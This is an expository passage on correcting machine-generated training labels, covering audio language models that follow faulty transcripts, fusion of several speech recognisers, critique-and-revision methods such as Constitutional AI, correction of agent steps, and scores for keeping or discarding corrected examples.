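A corrector that is given the audio may still miss errors, because audio language models tend to follow written text when it conflicts with the recording. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) tested this with 57,602 examples in eight languages. Each example combined a recording, a transcript with one wrong detail, such as "five cats" for "three cats", and a question about that detail. The prompt warned that the transcript might be incorrect and told the model to answer from the audio, but Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed the transcript 16.6% of the time, GPT-4o 23.2% and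 Qwen2-Audio 63.2%.

Poor speech recognition doesn't explain this, because Gemini answered 97% of the questions correctly from the audio alone. When Billa replaced the audio with an automatic transcript of it, so that both sources were text, Gemini followed the false transcript only 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. With the original audio, Gemini followed the false transcript in 8% of the English examples and 32% of the Chinese ones.

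*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect inside two open models. Information from the recording was still present in the network, but the components that processed the text suppressed it. Disabling those components in Qwen2-Audio raised the share of answers that matched the recording from 33% to 82% on examples with a changed adjective. The order of the inputs also mattered for this model, which followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came last and about half the time when the audio came last. Ultravox, the other model, favoured the text in either order. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a trained corrector, the order made no difference to the student's test WER.

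The wording of the prompt had a large effect in Billa's English and Japanese examples. Gemini followed the false transcript 19% of the time when the prompt said the transcript might contain errors, and 3.8% when it called the transcript deliberately corrupted. Asking Gemini to write out the speech before answering raised the rate to 33%. The examples were questions with two possible answers, so the same wording may work differently when a model corrects a whole transcript. A strong warning could also raise the break rate, and a pilot test would show whether it does.

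### Combining several recognisers

Different recognisers make different mistakes, so a good place to look for errors is where they disagree. *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* (Prakash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of combining recognisers. It used Whisper Large V3, NVIDIA's Parakeet and Icefall, a much smaller in-house model trained mostly on call-centre speech.

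The first method was voting. When the three recognisers differed on a line, the pipeline ranked them by how closely each agreed with the others. It compared the top two word by word and used the third to settle disagreements. If all three differed, it kept the top-ranked version.

The second method combined all three versions into a single line with the disagreements marked, then gave that line to a text corrector, Llama 3.2 1B. In the paper's example, the speaker had said "all right you too bye". One recogniser wrote "all right two bye" and the other two wrote "right too bye". Voting could not produce the correct line because no recogniser had written "you". A text corrector could guess the word from the common phrase "you too".

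The third method gave Qwen2-Audio the same marked line and the recording, so it could check whether the speaker had said "you". The researchers fine-tuned both correctors on 27,000 examples with reference labels, totalling 289 hours of customer-service conversations from the data company DefinedAI.

They then used each method to label two training sets and trained a new Icefall recogniser on each set of labels. The training sets were 1,410 hours of other DefinedAI conversations and LibriSpeech, which is 960 hours of audiobooks. In the table, label WER measures how much the labels differ from the human ones. The call-centre student figures are averages over four test sets (banking, insurance, retail and telecoms), and the LibriSpeech student figures are for its easier test set.

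| Labels | Call-centre label WER | Call-centre student WER | LibriSpeech label WER | LibriSpeech student WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 9.30% | – | 3.40% |
| Voting | 14.36% | 10.50% | 1.94% | 3.38% |
| Text corrector | 11.60% | 9.45% | 2.83% | 3.87% |
| Audio corrector | 9.30% | 9.05% | 1.95% | 3.22% |

On the call-centre speech, both correctors improved the labels and the students trained on them. The student trained on the text corrector's labels was almost as good as the one trained on human labels, and the student trained on the audio corrector's labels was slightly better on all four test sets.

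Prakash and colleagues suggest that the audio corrector's labels may have been more accurate than the human ones. Another possible explanation is that the correctors had learned from 289 hours of reference labels that the students never saw. To check this, the researchers added those hours to the training data of their baseline recognisers, which lowered WER by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The gain over voting was much larger, at 1.3 to 1.6 points, but the lead over human labels was only 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the extra data could account for much of that lead.

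On LibriSpeech, the text corrector produced less accurate labels than voting did, and the student trained on them was also less accurate. Parakeet's training data had included LibriSpeech, and its transcripts had a WER of 1.12%, compared with 3.30% for Whisper and 9.37% for Icefall. The text corrector was trained on customer-service conversations. Icefall was the most accurate of the three recognisers on the four test sets of those conversations, so the corrector may have learned to favour Icefall's transcripts, which were the least accurate on LibriSpeech. The audio corrector had the same training but also received the recording, and its labels were about as accurate as those from voting. Parakeet's transcripts alone had a lower WER than any of the combined versions.

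The LibriSpeech results also show that small differences in label WER don't predict the student's WER well. Voting and the audio corrector produced almost equally accurate labels, but the students trained on those labels differed by 0.16 points in WER. The student trained on human labels was no better than the one trained on the voted labels.

The correctors also helped on speech from other companies' call centres, though usually by less. At one medical call centre, label WER fell from 12.9% with voting to 11.4% with the text corrector and 9.9% with the audio corrector. At two telecoms call centres, the text corrector improved on voting by at most 0.2 points and the audio corrector by about 1 point.

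Several guesses from one recogniser take less work to obtain, but separate recognisers provide more information. *RECOVER* (Kumar and Sachdeva, 2026), which describes a system for restoring names in transcripts, compared the two on Earnings-21, counting errors only in the names of people, companies and products. Whisper's WER on those words was 15.9%. Merging five Whisper versions by vote and correcting the result with GPT-4o reduced it to 9.6%, and using one version from each of five recognisers reduced it to 7.4%. On very noisy air-traffic recordings, merging Whisper's five versions before correction raised the overall WER from 35.8% to 40.5%, because it added spurious words.

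A corrector can choose the wrong words even when the right ones are among the guesses it receives. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2025) studies correctors that receive guesses from both a speech recogniser and a lip-reading model. It reports a case in which the corrector chose "to wait" although another of the lip-reading guesses had the correct "to win".

Differences in format need to be removed before the transcripts are compared, so that they don't distract the corrector. *WenetSpeech-Yue* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this when building 21,800 hours of Cantonese training data from the output of three recognisers. It converted traditional characters to simplified ones, removed punctuation and standardised numbers and dates, then combined the three transcripts by voting. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, made minimal changes to the result, with all three versions as context.

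### Supplying names and documents

If every recogniser misses a name, comparing their transcripts won't recover it, and even the recording may not settle how to spell it. A list of likely names can help. Kumar and Sachdeva tested several correctors, all using GPT-4o-mini, on Earnings-21. Without a list, the ones that could rewrite the text removed 11% to 13% of the errors in names but raised the overall WER. With a list, correctors removed 28% to 33% of the errors in names.

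The most accurate corrector on names received the list in an ordinary prompt, but it changed 5.85% of the words in the transcript, although names made up only 1.75%. It also left out about 1,500 more words than the original transcript did, and a student trained on such labels could learn to skip words. *RECOVER* allows the corrector only to replace a phrase with a similarly spelled entry from the list. A second call to the language model then reviews each change. This version removed 28% of the errors in names, compared with 33% for the ordinary prompt, but changed only 0.21% of the words.

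The restriction makes an incomplete list fairly safe, since the system usually leaves a missing name unchanged. With half the list removed, it still eliminated 16% of the errors in names, and with three quarters removed it eliminated 8%. Adding 769 irrelevant names to the full list of 1,013 lowered the error reduction by about 2 percentage points. But the system never corrects names absent from the list, so if the list leaves out names from a particular community, the errors in those names will recur throughout the training labels.

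A list can also lead the corrector to put a name where it doesn't belong. With GPT-4o, *RECOVER* raised the share of names it found from 79% to 87%, but the share of names in its output that were correct fell from 93% to 90%.

Documents such as glossaries can supply terms in the same way. *Training-Free Contextual ASR via SpeechLLM-Based Error-Aware Selective Retrieval* (2026) describes a speech model that marks doubtful technical terms in its transcript. The system looks up related terminology for those terms only, and the model then transcribes the recording again using the first transcript and the retrieved terms.

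### Prompting a corrector or training one

A prompted corrector needs reference labels only for the pilot test and any examples in the prompt. A trained corrector needs recordings with reference labels to learn how to turn the source model's transcripts into the correct text. Liu and colleagues used between 10.8 and 21.8 hours of labelled recordings, and Prakash and colleagues used 289 hours.

In Ding and Qian's Mandarin experiment, corrections from language models prompted with only the text did little to help the student model until the researchers filtered them. Trained on raw pseudo-labels, the student had a WER of 15.9% on meetings. With every correction kept, its WER was 16.9% when the corrector was a Qwen model built for programming and 16.2% when it was the general-purpose Yi-Large. The student's WER fell to 15.8% when Yi-Large was also asked to calculate the WER between the uncorrected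 and corrected transcripts, even though its calculations were often wrong.

Hao and colleagues compared prompting and training on the same model. Qwen3-8B made the public Frisian transcripts worse with every prompt. After fine-tuning on 5.5 hours of labelled speech, it no longer did so, but it left 97.3% of the sentences unchanged and lowered WER only from 13.5% to 13.4%. It still did far worse than GPT-5.1, which had no such training, so the small amount of labelled speech did not make up for the smaller model's weaker Frisian.

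The way they made the training examples may have contributed. They trained their recogniser on the same recordings it then transcribed for the corrector. Recognisers usually make fewer errors on speech they were trained on, so the corrector's training examples probably contained fewer errors than transcripts of new speech would. Liu and colleagues' pipeline has the same weakness from the second round onwards, once Whisper has been trained on the hand-labelled set. One way to avoid this is to split the labelled recordings in two, train a recogniser on each half, and have each one transcribe the other half.

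Training can also make a model worse at using audio. Billa fine-tuned the language-model part of Ultravox on recordings with both accurate and false transcripts. On new types of conflict between audio and transcript, the model then followed the false transcript 25.5% of the time, down from 49.4%. But its accuracy on questions with only the audio fell from 80% to 56%. Testing a corrector on audio alone before and after training would reveal such a loss.

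## Correcting a language model's answers and an agent's actions

A chatbot's answer has no single right wording, so correcting it usually starts with a *critique*, a short description of what is wrong. The answer is then rewritten to remove the fault, and the student trains on this *revision*.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this procedure at Anthropic to make an assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. The supervised phase of their method had five steps:

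1. The source model, an assistant trained only to be helpful, answered a prompt designed to provoke harmful content. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
2. An instruction asked the same model how its answer was harmful. Its critique was that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. A second instruction asked for a version without the harmful content. The revision advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble.
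4. The model critiqued and revised its latest version again, until there were four revisions. Each round used one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, so the instructions varied in emphasis.
5. A pretrained model with no assistant training learned from the original prompts paired with the revisions from every round. The training data left out the critiques.

This produced about 731,000 revisions from 182,831 prompts. Bai and colleagues also included two ordinary answers for each of 135,296 requests for help, so that the student would stay useful.

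People who compared the models in conversation found the student less harmful but also less helpful than the source model. Each round of revision also made the answers less harmful and less helpful, according to scoring models trained on human preferences. A second phase, which used reinforcement learning, reduced the harm much further.

These conditions suited correction because the prompts were meant to provoke harm, so many of the first answers were bad and there were fewer good ones to make worse. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. Wrong critiques do limited damage when the pipeline discards them, but some newer methods train the student on the critiques themselves.

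### Correctors trained for the job

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small, separate model to correct other models' answers. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators revised answers from several open models, leaving an answer alone if it already met a set of written principles. The corrector first learned to copy, training on examples whose target was the original answer. It then learned to produce the revised answer from the question and the original answer. *Stream Aligner* (2025) applies the same idea sentence by sentence, copying good sentences and rewriting bad ones.

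Ji and colleagues tested their corrector on 11 source models. They report that the version with 7 billion parameters improved helpfulness by an average of 68.9% across a test of empathy and a test of reasoning about dialogues, and by an average of 21.9% across two sets of safety questions. On one of the safety sets, the corrector made three source models' answers less helpful.

Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) needed far less data in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*. Annotators scored 1,000 answers, listed their strengths and weaknesses, and rewrote them accordingly. The researchers trained Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, on these examples and had it rewrite ChatGPT's answers. The rewrites won 56.6% of comparisons with the originals. When the model revised its own rewrites, the win rate rose to 61.9% after two passes and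 65.9% after five.

The model was worse at finding faults than at revising answers. With ChatGPT as the judge, its critiques scored 3.2 out of 5 for covering known errors, compared with 3.7 for ChatGPT's own critiques. When the model received a detailed critique, its revisions scored 4.9 for following that critique.

### What a win rate measures

The comparisons with ChatGPT used 80 questions. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a tie counted as half a win. A win rate of 56.6% therefore means that wins exceeded losses by 13 percentage points. That could mean 13% wins and no losses, or 57% wins and 43% losses, so the win rate doesn't measure the break rate. With only 80 questions, the 95% margin of error is up to 11 points either way, so the first pass is hard to distinguish from no improvement. The result after five passes is clearer. Human judges gave the first pass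 a win rate of 58.2%, counting only pairs on which at least three of five judges agreed.

A judge may also favor answers for their style. When GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's original answer, the revision was typically shorter or had lost its list formatting. This preference counted against the corrector here, but it could favor a corrector that adds detail and headings without fixing any errors. Jin and colleagues' corrector did poorly on mathematics and coding questions, which are among the easiest to check for correctness.

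The judge's instructions also matter. Bai and colleagues told their human judges to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. They think this is why two of their models were much closer in harmlessness than in their earlier study, which had no such instruction.

A 2-billion-parameter corrector from Ji and colleagues raised GPT-4 Turbo's *length-controlled* win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for long answers, from 55.0% to 58.3%. When answers can be checked, the rates at which a corrector fixes wrong answers and breaks right ones are more informative than any win rate.

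### Leaving good answers alone

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization* that their first corrector changed good and bad answers alike. Its training examples came from a dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each question. The corrector always received a lower-ranked answer and learned to produce the top-ranked one, so every example required a change.

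The researchers scored answers before and after correction with a *reward model*, which estimates how much people would like an answer. The line that best fits their results is

revised score = 0.32 × original score + 2.37

Answers that started with a score below about 3.5 tended to improve, and answers that started above it tended to get worse.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues ran this first corrector on new answers and measured how much each revision raised the reward score. They labelled an answer "major revise" if the score rose by more than 1.0, and generally "minor revise" if it rose by 0.3 to 1.0 and "no revise" if it rose by less. They then trained the corrector to write the label before its answer. The labels depend on how much a revision helps, so a bad answer that the corrector can't improve also gets "no revise".

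Four reward models scored the results. The new corrector improved 14.0% of the answers that GPT-4 had ranked best and made 10.1% worse. It improved 82.5% of the lowest-ranked answers and made 4.4% worse. Only 32.7% of the first corrector's changes to top-ranked answers were improvements, compared with 55.7% of the new one's. One of the four reward models had also supplied the training labels, which favours the new corrector. Chen and colleagues note that the new corrector is sometimes too cautious to change poor answers it could have improved.

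They then trained a student, the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, first on corrected versions of its own answers and then on corrected answers from the larger Qwen1.5 32B. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10, rose from 6.33 to 7.32. Correction may explain little of that gain, because training only on the larger model's answers raised the score to 7.06 without correction and 7.11 with it. The researchers did not run the two-stage training with uncorrected answers, so how much correction added to the 7.32 is unknown.

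### Correcting known errors

Correcting a model's output is easier when its common errors are already known. In *Error-Aware Knowledge Distillation via Targeted Revision for Customer-Service Summarization*, Lee, Guo and colleagues (2025) wanted smaller models to take over GPT-3.5's task of summarising customers' earlier contacts with eBay. Experts first audited 401 of GPT-3.5's summaries, which covered chats with a bot, chats with staff, emails and web forms. They sorted the errors into seven categories: content, entities such as order numbers, other data such as dates, the type of customer, unnecessary information, inferred feelings, and language. In the summaries of bot chats, 38% of the errors were needless mentions that the customer had asked for a human agent, and 24% were claims that the customer was frustrated when the customer hadn't said so.

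The researchers chose errors that were frequent, important to the business or easy to fix with a simple prompt. Llama 3.1 70B then corrected 40,000 training summaries, using one prompt for each type of error. Nearly all the prompts were instructions to delete something, and only one included the original messages along with the summary. The corrector therefore could not restore missing facts, which accounted for 16.5% of the errors in bot chats.

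The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 for GPT-3.5 and one of the students, Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows the ratings with an added prompt that removes repeated information.

| Summaries of | GPT-3.5 | Student, original labels | Student, corrected labels | Student, repetition also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot chats | 2.53 | 2.48 | 3.44 | 3.27 |
| Staff chats | 3.97 | 3.95 | 4.37 | 4.44 |
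| Web forms | 4.03 | 4.19 | 4.33 | 4.01 |
| Emails | 1.49 | 1.59 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

The prompt against repetition made 39% of the web-form summaries worse but only 3% of the staff-chat summaries. On web forms, six of the seven students trained on its output did worse than with the original labels. A break rate measured on one type of text may be far too low for another. The effect of corrections also depends on the student. Gemma 3 1B improved from 1.97 to 3.52 on bot chats after the first set of corrections but fell from 3.78 to 3.00 on web forms. Lee and colleagues suspect that small models learn to delete too much.

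GPT-4.1 mini rated the chats and web forms, and GPT-4o rated the emails. Their ratings agreed moderately with human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.53. The judges applied the same error categories that had guided the corrections, so the scores partly measure how well the students learned eBay's preferences about what to leave out. That is useful to eBay, but it doesn't show that the summaries became more accurate.

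### One wrong step and four training targets

An agent's record consists of many steps, and a corrector can judge each one in its context. Suppose a shop's support agent must confirm a customer's identity before it changes an order. A customer writes that an order arrived broken and asks for a refund, and the agent issues the refund immediately. The corrector's critique is that the agent skipped the identity check the shop's policy requires. Its corrected step asks the customer for the email address on the order. This one correction can become four different training targets:

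| Training target | What the student learns to do | What this teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected step | Ask for the email address after reading the customer's message | The right action here, without the reason |
| Critique | Explain why the refund was wrong | The rule and how the step broke it |
| Preferred and rejected pair | Make the request for the email address more likely relative to the refund | Which step is better, along with any incidental difference between the two |
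| The student's own rewrite | Produce the version it wrote itself after reading the critique | The right action in wording the student already tends to use |

Ji and colleagues trained on pairs that marked a model's original answer as rejected and the corrector's version as preferred. After three rounds, the model's answers were safer and more helpful, whereas three rounds on the original preference data improved only helpfulness. A student trained on pairs may learn the wrong difference. If the corrector's steps are always more polite than the agent's, the student might learn to be polite but still skip the identity check.

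*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques with corrected steps as training targets. Four student models attempted airline and retail customer-service tasks from the τ²-Bench benchmark and shopping tasks on WebShop, a simulated online store. Gemma 4 31B, which had access to reference solutions and marking criteria that the students did not, marked every step as right or wrong and wrote a critique and a corrected step for each wrong one. The researchers then trained each student on the same records with different targets, keeping the right steps in the data at a tenth of the weight.

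The average success rate over the eight combinations of student and benchmark was 42.8% before training. It rose to 51.2% after training on corrected steps, 57.4% on critiques and 59.5% on both. Training on both had an average advantage of 8.4 points over corrected steps alone, but much of this came from Nemotron 3 Nano on WebShop, where the advantage was 27.3 points. Without that combination, the average advantage is 5.6 points.

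The training context for the critique target included the agent's wrong step and a message saying that it was wrong. The tests included no such message, so learning to explain mistakes seems to have helped the students avoid them. Seeing the mistake made little difference by itself, as average success was 52.5% when the context included it but the target was only the corrected step.

Removing the corrector's extra information also lowered the three smaller students' success on the customer-service tasks, by an average of 7.5 points. The weakest student, Gemma 4 E2B, fell from 46.6% to 34.2%, slightly below the 35.9% it reached when it trained only on corrected steps from a corrector that had the information.

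### Correcting the mistakes the student makes

A mistake early in a long task changes the situation for every later step. A student that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error about 36% of the time. If it has trained only on records of an expert's successes, it has seen few examples of what to do after a mistake. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes how an error at one step leads to errors at later steps.

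Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) with the DAgger ("dataset aggregation") algorithm. The student performs the task, and an expert labels the right action in each situation that comes up. The student then trains again on these labels and all the earlier ones. According to *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the expert and the student share control while gathering the data. In tests on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger beat earlier methods.

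Zeng and colleagues found that training the three smaller students on WebShop records produced by the expert, Gemma 4 31B, lowered their success rates from 24–43% to 15–19%. After training, the students kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns. On the customer-service tasks, however, two of the three students did better with the expert's records than with critiques and corrections of their own records, and best with a mixture of both.

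In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked how much of each training record should come from the student. Their teacher was a copy of the untrained student with extra written guidance on the task. Either model could produce the earlier steps, and either could write the current one. In every case, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word.

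They tested all four combinations with three models in four environments. In 10 of the 12 cases, success was highest when the student produced the earlier steps and the teacher wrote the current one. The advantage over records written entirely by the teacher was modest, from −0.6 to 3.9 points. Records written entirely by the student gave the lowest success in all 12 cases, but mixing a small share of them with the other kinds helped.

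In a sample of the training data, 83% to 85% of the student's histories contained an uncorrected earlier error, compared with 14% to 19% of the teacher's. The student's histories thus gave the teacher many more chances to demonstrate a recovery. But the teacher struggled to finish steps that the student had partly written. For Qwen3-8B, the share of appropriate continuations fell from 80% when the teacher wrote the whole step to 56% when it continued the student's.

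Gao and colleagues also tested how trained versions of Qwen3-14B continued from 100 flawed histories in each of three environments. The version trained on student histories with teacher-written steps corrected the most errors and completed the most tasks.

In the shop example, correcting the transcript so that the agent asks for the email address before issuing a refund teaches the student to avoid the mistake. To teach the student to recover from the mistake, a second example could leave the premature refund in the record and have the corrector write the next step, such as telling the customer that the shop still needs to confirm their identity.

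### Having the student write the correction

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes a solution and a teacher gives its probabilities for each next word. The student then adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows why this can fail when the solution is wrong. On mathematics problems that the teacher could usually solve, it reached the right answer 82% of the time when it started from the beginning, but only 29% when it continued from late in the student's wrong solution. In half of those failures, it gave the student's wrong answer. Yet when the researchers asked the teacher to list the errors in these solutions, 73% to 81% of the errors it listed were real.

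Their method uses this ability to recognise errors. The teacher receives the correct answer and writes a critique of the student's solution. The student keeps its work up to the last error, reads the critique and rewrites the rest. The teacher then scores the rewrite using the critique, while the student learns to produce the rewrite without it. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the method outperformed ordinary on-policy distillation by an average of 4.6 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 4.1 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter student.

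Who wrote the correction made little difference. Accuracy was 0.7 points lower when the teacher wrote the new ending, which is close to the normal variation between runs of about 0.5 points. The critique mattered much more. When the student saw only the correct answer, accuracy fell by 5.9 points, to below that of ordinary on-policy distillation. The researchers think the student learned to state the answer without working it out.

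A corrector can also err by justifying an answer instead of checking it. Yu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Stepwise-Querying*, give the example of √((x − 1)²) = 2, with a draft answer of x = 3. A model asked to explain that answer may confirm that 3 works and miss the other solution, −1. They prompt the teacher to derive each step from the problem before comparing it with the draft. Students trained on the resulting solutions had the highest score in 14 of 16 comparisons with three published methods. In all 16, they beat students trained on explanations of the draft answer.

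A small pilot by Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, was less encouraging. They took wrong mathematics solutions from two student models, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in each solution and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the student that could also see a worked solution continued from the error, and the researchers kept the corrections that passed verification. These corrections replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the updates in a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student.

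The more corrections the students trained on, the better they predicted new ones. But when they had to continue from a wrong solution on their own, all the versions trained on corrections recovered less often than the version trained without them. Training on corrections alone also reduced accuracy on five sets of competition problems, by 7.3 points for the smaller student and 2.4 points for the larger, compared with the untrained model.

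The pilot is too small to rule out a benefit. It used 125 questions for one model and 102 for the other, with only 25 and 20 reserved for testing. The models already solved 86% to 92% of the test questions before this training. The agents that Gao and colleagues found good at recovery had trained on 646 to 3,000 tasks, with new student mistakes in each of eight rounds. Neither study tested whether the number of tasks or the new mistakes caused the difference in results.

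Qiu and Agarwal also found that a model can repair a solution without recognising what is wrong with it. The teacher recovered from between 75% and 89% of the errors when it could see the worked solution, and from between 49% and 66% when it could not. But when asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, it identified only 13% to 26% of the flawed ones as wrong. The much higher figures in the critique-guided study are not comparable, because that teacher saw only wrong solutions and the researchers checked only the errors it listed. Anyone who plans to train on critiques should therefore test the corrector on both right and wrong answers, and count the errors it misses as well as its false alarms.

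## Scores for keeping, correcting or discarding an example

After correction, a pipeline can train on an example's original label, train on its corrected label, or discard the example. In the earlier case, 60 of 100 labels are right at the start, and the corrector fixes 40% of the wrong labels and breaks 5% of the right ones. Then 57 examples have a right label in both versions, 3 only in the original, 16 only in the correction and 24 in neither. Using every correction gives 73 right labels and 27 wrong ones. With a perfect score, the pipeline would use the original for the 3 examples and the correction for the 16, and would discard the 24, leaving 76 examples with no wrong labels.

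In that case, discarding examples matters much more than choosing between the original and the correction. When 90 of 100 labels start out right, the two matter about equally, because 4 or 5 examples are right only in the original and about 6 are right in neither version. Using the correction by default is risky at that level of accuracy, because Kudryavtsev and colleagues saw a text-only corrector break many lines that were already right.

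Real scores only approximate the perfect one, and each has its own blind spot:

| Score | How to compute it | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit size | Error rate between the original and the correction | Lines the corrector rewrote heavily | Errors the corrector left alone |
| Source model's confidence | Average log-probability of the words in the transcript | Lines the source model found hard | Confident errors |
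| Agreement with an independent model | Error rate between the label and another model's transcript | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models make |
| Agreement with similar examples | Weighted count of near neighbours with a different label | Isolated wrong labels | Groups of similar examples with the same wrong label |
| Trained classifier | Prediction learned from examples with reference labels | Failures like those in its training data | New kinds of failure |
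| Language-model judge | A model's rating of one label, or its choice between two | Implausible text | Plausible errors |

### Edit size

Xi and colleagues designed LLM-Filter on the assumption that a line is probably right if a language model changes little in it. They were building a recogniser for speech that mixes Mandarin and English within a sentence. They trained their first model on 200 hours of mixed speech and 100 hours of English audiobooks, all with reference labels. It then transcribed 1,000 hours of Mandarin and 860 hours of English audiobooks, which they treated as unlabelled. GPT-4o corrected the transcripts without access to the audio. The filter's cut-off was a 10% change, measured in characters for Mandarin and words for English. They trained a student model on the corrected lines that passed, plus the original 300 hours, and used it as the source model for the next round.

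This cut-off can discard good repairs in short lines, such as GPT-4o's change of "blas" to "blasts", which had an edit size of 14%.

The table gives error rates on test recordings. The English column under mixed speech counts only the English words in those sentences.

| Training labels | Mixed speech | English words in mixed speech | Mandarin | English audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels for 300 hours | 14.3% | 31.5% | 26.1% | 9.2% |
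| Plus unfiltered pseudo-labels, one round | 13.3% | 31.1% | 20.9% | 7.3% |
| Plus corrected and filtered labels, round 1 | 12.6% | 30.1% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Round 2 | 11.8% | 28.3% | 16.6% | 4.5% |
| Round 3 | 11.6% | 28.2% | 16.5% | 4.5% |
| Reference labels for everything | 10.5% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 4.5% |

Xi and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 13% on mixed speech, but that compares three rounds of filtered training with one round of unfiltered training. After one round each, the improvement was about 5%, and the filtered student did slightly worse on the audiobooks. They give no results for further rounds without the filter, so repetition alone might account for some of the later gains.

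In the first round, GPT-4o returned corrections for 687 of the 1,000 Mandarin hours, and the filter kept 267 of those, or 39%. The kept labels still had a character error rate (CER) of 21.4%, so GPT-4o had made few or no changes to lines that averaged about one error for every five characters. By the third round, the CER of the kept labels had fallen to 13.4%, still above the 10% cut-off.

A small edit shows that two models agree on the text, but the text may still be wrong. A text-only corrector has no basis for changing wrong words that make a plausible sentence, and it may also leave a line unchanged if it can't decipher it. In one training example, the speaker says that every stop feels like a return to the 1950s. The recogniser got one character wrong and wrote the English word "dye" for the final character, 代, which sounds similar. GPT-4o corrected the first error but left "dye" in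 place. The edit size was 8%, so the line passed. Xi and colleagues suggest that such errors helped the student by giving it extra examples of mixed language, which might explain why it beat the fully supervised model on English words in mixed speech. The same label would just be an error in training data for a Mandarin-only recogniser.

### Separating selection from correction

An edit-size filter discards the heaviest corrections. The student then differs from an unfiltered one in two ways, because its labels have changed and because it trains on a different, probably easier, set of recordings. Part of any benefit comes from this selection. Training four students would separate the two effects:

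| | All examples | Only examples that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | Student A | Student C |
| Corrected labels | Student B | Student D |

The difference between students A and C is the effect of selection, and the difference between C and D is the effect of correction on the selected examples. A fifth student, trained on a random sample with as many hours as C's training set, would show how much having less data hurts performance.

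Ding and Qian report Mandarin results for three of the four cells. On meetings, the WER was 15.9% for A, between 15.8% and 16.2% for B (depending on the prompt), and 15.0% for D. Without a result for C, we can't tell whether the improvement in D required the corrections. If C also reached 15.0%, the language model would be useful only as a filter, and the pipeline could train on the recogniser's own words.

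Prakash and colleagues trained every student model on the same unfiltered recordings, so data selection can't explain why text-corrected labels beat voted labels on call-centre speech.

### The source model's confidence

A recogniser gives each *token* (a word or part of a word) a probability as it writes. Kahn and colleagues turned these into a score for the whole line:

confidence = log P(transcript | recording) / number of tokens

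Dividing by the length stops the score from penalising long lines, but it also reduces the effect of a single doubtful word. If a recogniser gives one word a probability of 0.1 and the other four words in the line 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.58. With nineteen other words at 0.9, the mean rises to 0.81. A long line with a wrong drug name can therefore still score well. Scoring each line by its least certain word would catch the error, but would also flag more rare words that are right.

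Average confidence also misses a transcript that stops too early, since the model may have high confidence in every word it wrote. Kahn and colleagues added rules to detect these transcripts and those in which the recogniser keeps repeating a phrase. On their noisier audiobooks, the rules and the confidence score together lowered the student's WER by up to 22.7% in relative terms.

Their recogniser had trained on similar speech. Chaparala and colleagues used police recordings, which were unlike anything most recognisers have trained on, and confidence was a poor guide there. They discarded lines with an average log-probability below −1, which means a typical token probability below 37%. In three of four combinations of city and recogniser, this changed the labels' WER by less than one percentage point. The exception was Whisper on the Chicago recordings, where dropping 1.4 of 23.9 hours reduced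 WER from 62% to 41%. Such a large change from so little audio suggests that the dropped lines contained long runs of invented words.

Confidence can also help choose between the original line and its correction. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, corrections improved 63.8% of the low-confidence lines in one dataset but only 17.5% of the high-confidence ones. Naderi and colleagues used the correction only when the recogniser was unsure. This would protect lines such as "cub bear teased his papa", in which an unguided corrector changed "teased" to "asked". The corrector's training data contained forms of "ask" 424 times and forms of "tease" 7 times.

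Another option is to use the corrector's own confidence. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* replaces the original only if the language model assigns higher confidence to its correction. But without the recording, this comparison can only measure which version is more likely as text.

### Agreement with an independent model

Waheed, Kadaoui and colleagues (2024), in *uDistil-Whisper*, compared six scores that need no reference labels. Whisper Large v2 transcribed about 100 hours of Arabic, and smaller versions of Whisper learned from the transcripts. The scores were:

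- *Agreement*: the WER between Whisper's transcript and one from SeamlessM4T, a separate speech model.
- *Speech–text similarity*: SONAR, a model that represents both recordings and sentences as vectors, converts the recording and the transcript, and the score is the dot product of the two vectors.
- *Confidence*: the geometric mean of Whisper's token probabilities.
- *Entropy*: how widely Whisper spreads its probability over alternative words.
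- *Text probability*: how likely the transcript is according to AceGPT, a language model that has no access to the audio.
- *Resynthesis*: a synthetic voice reads the transcript aloud, and a standard measure of speech quality compares the result with the recording.

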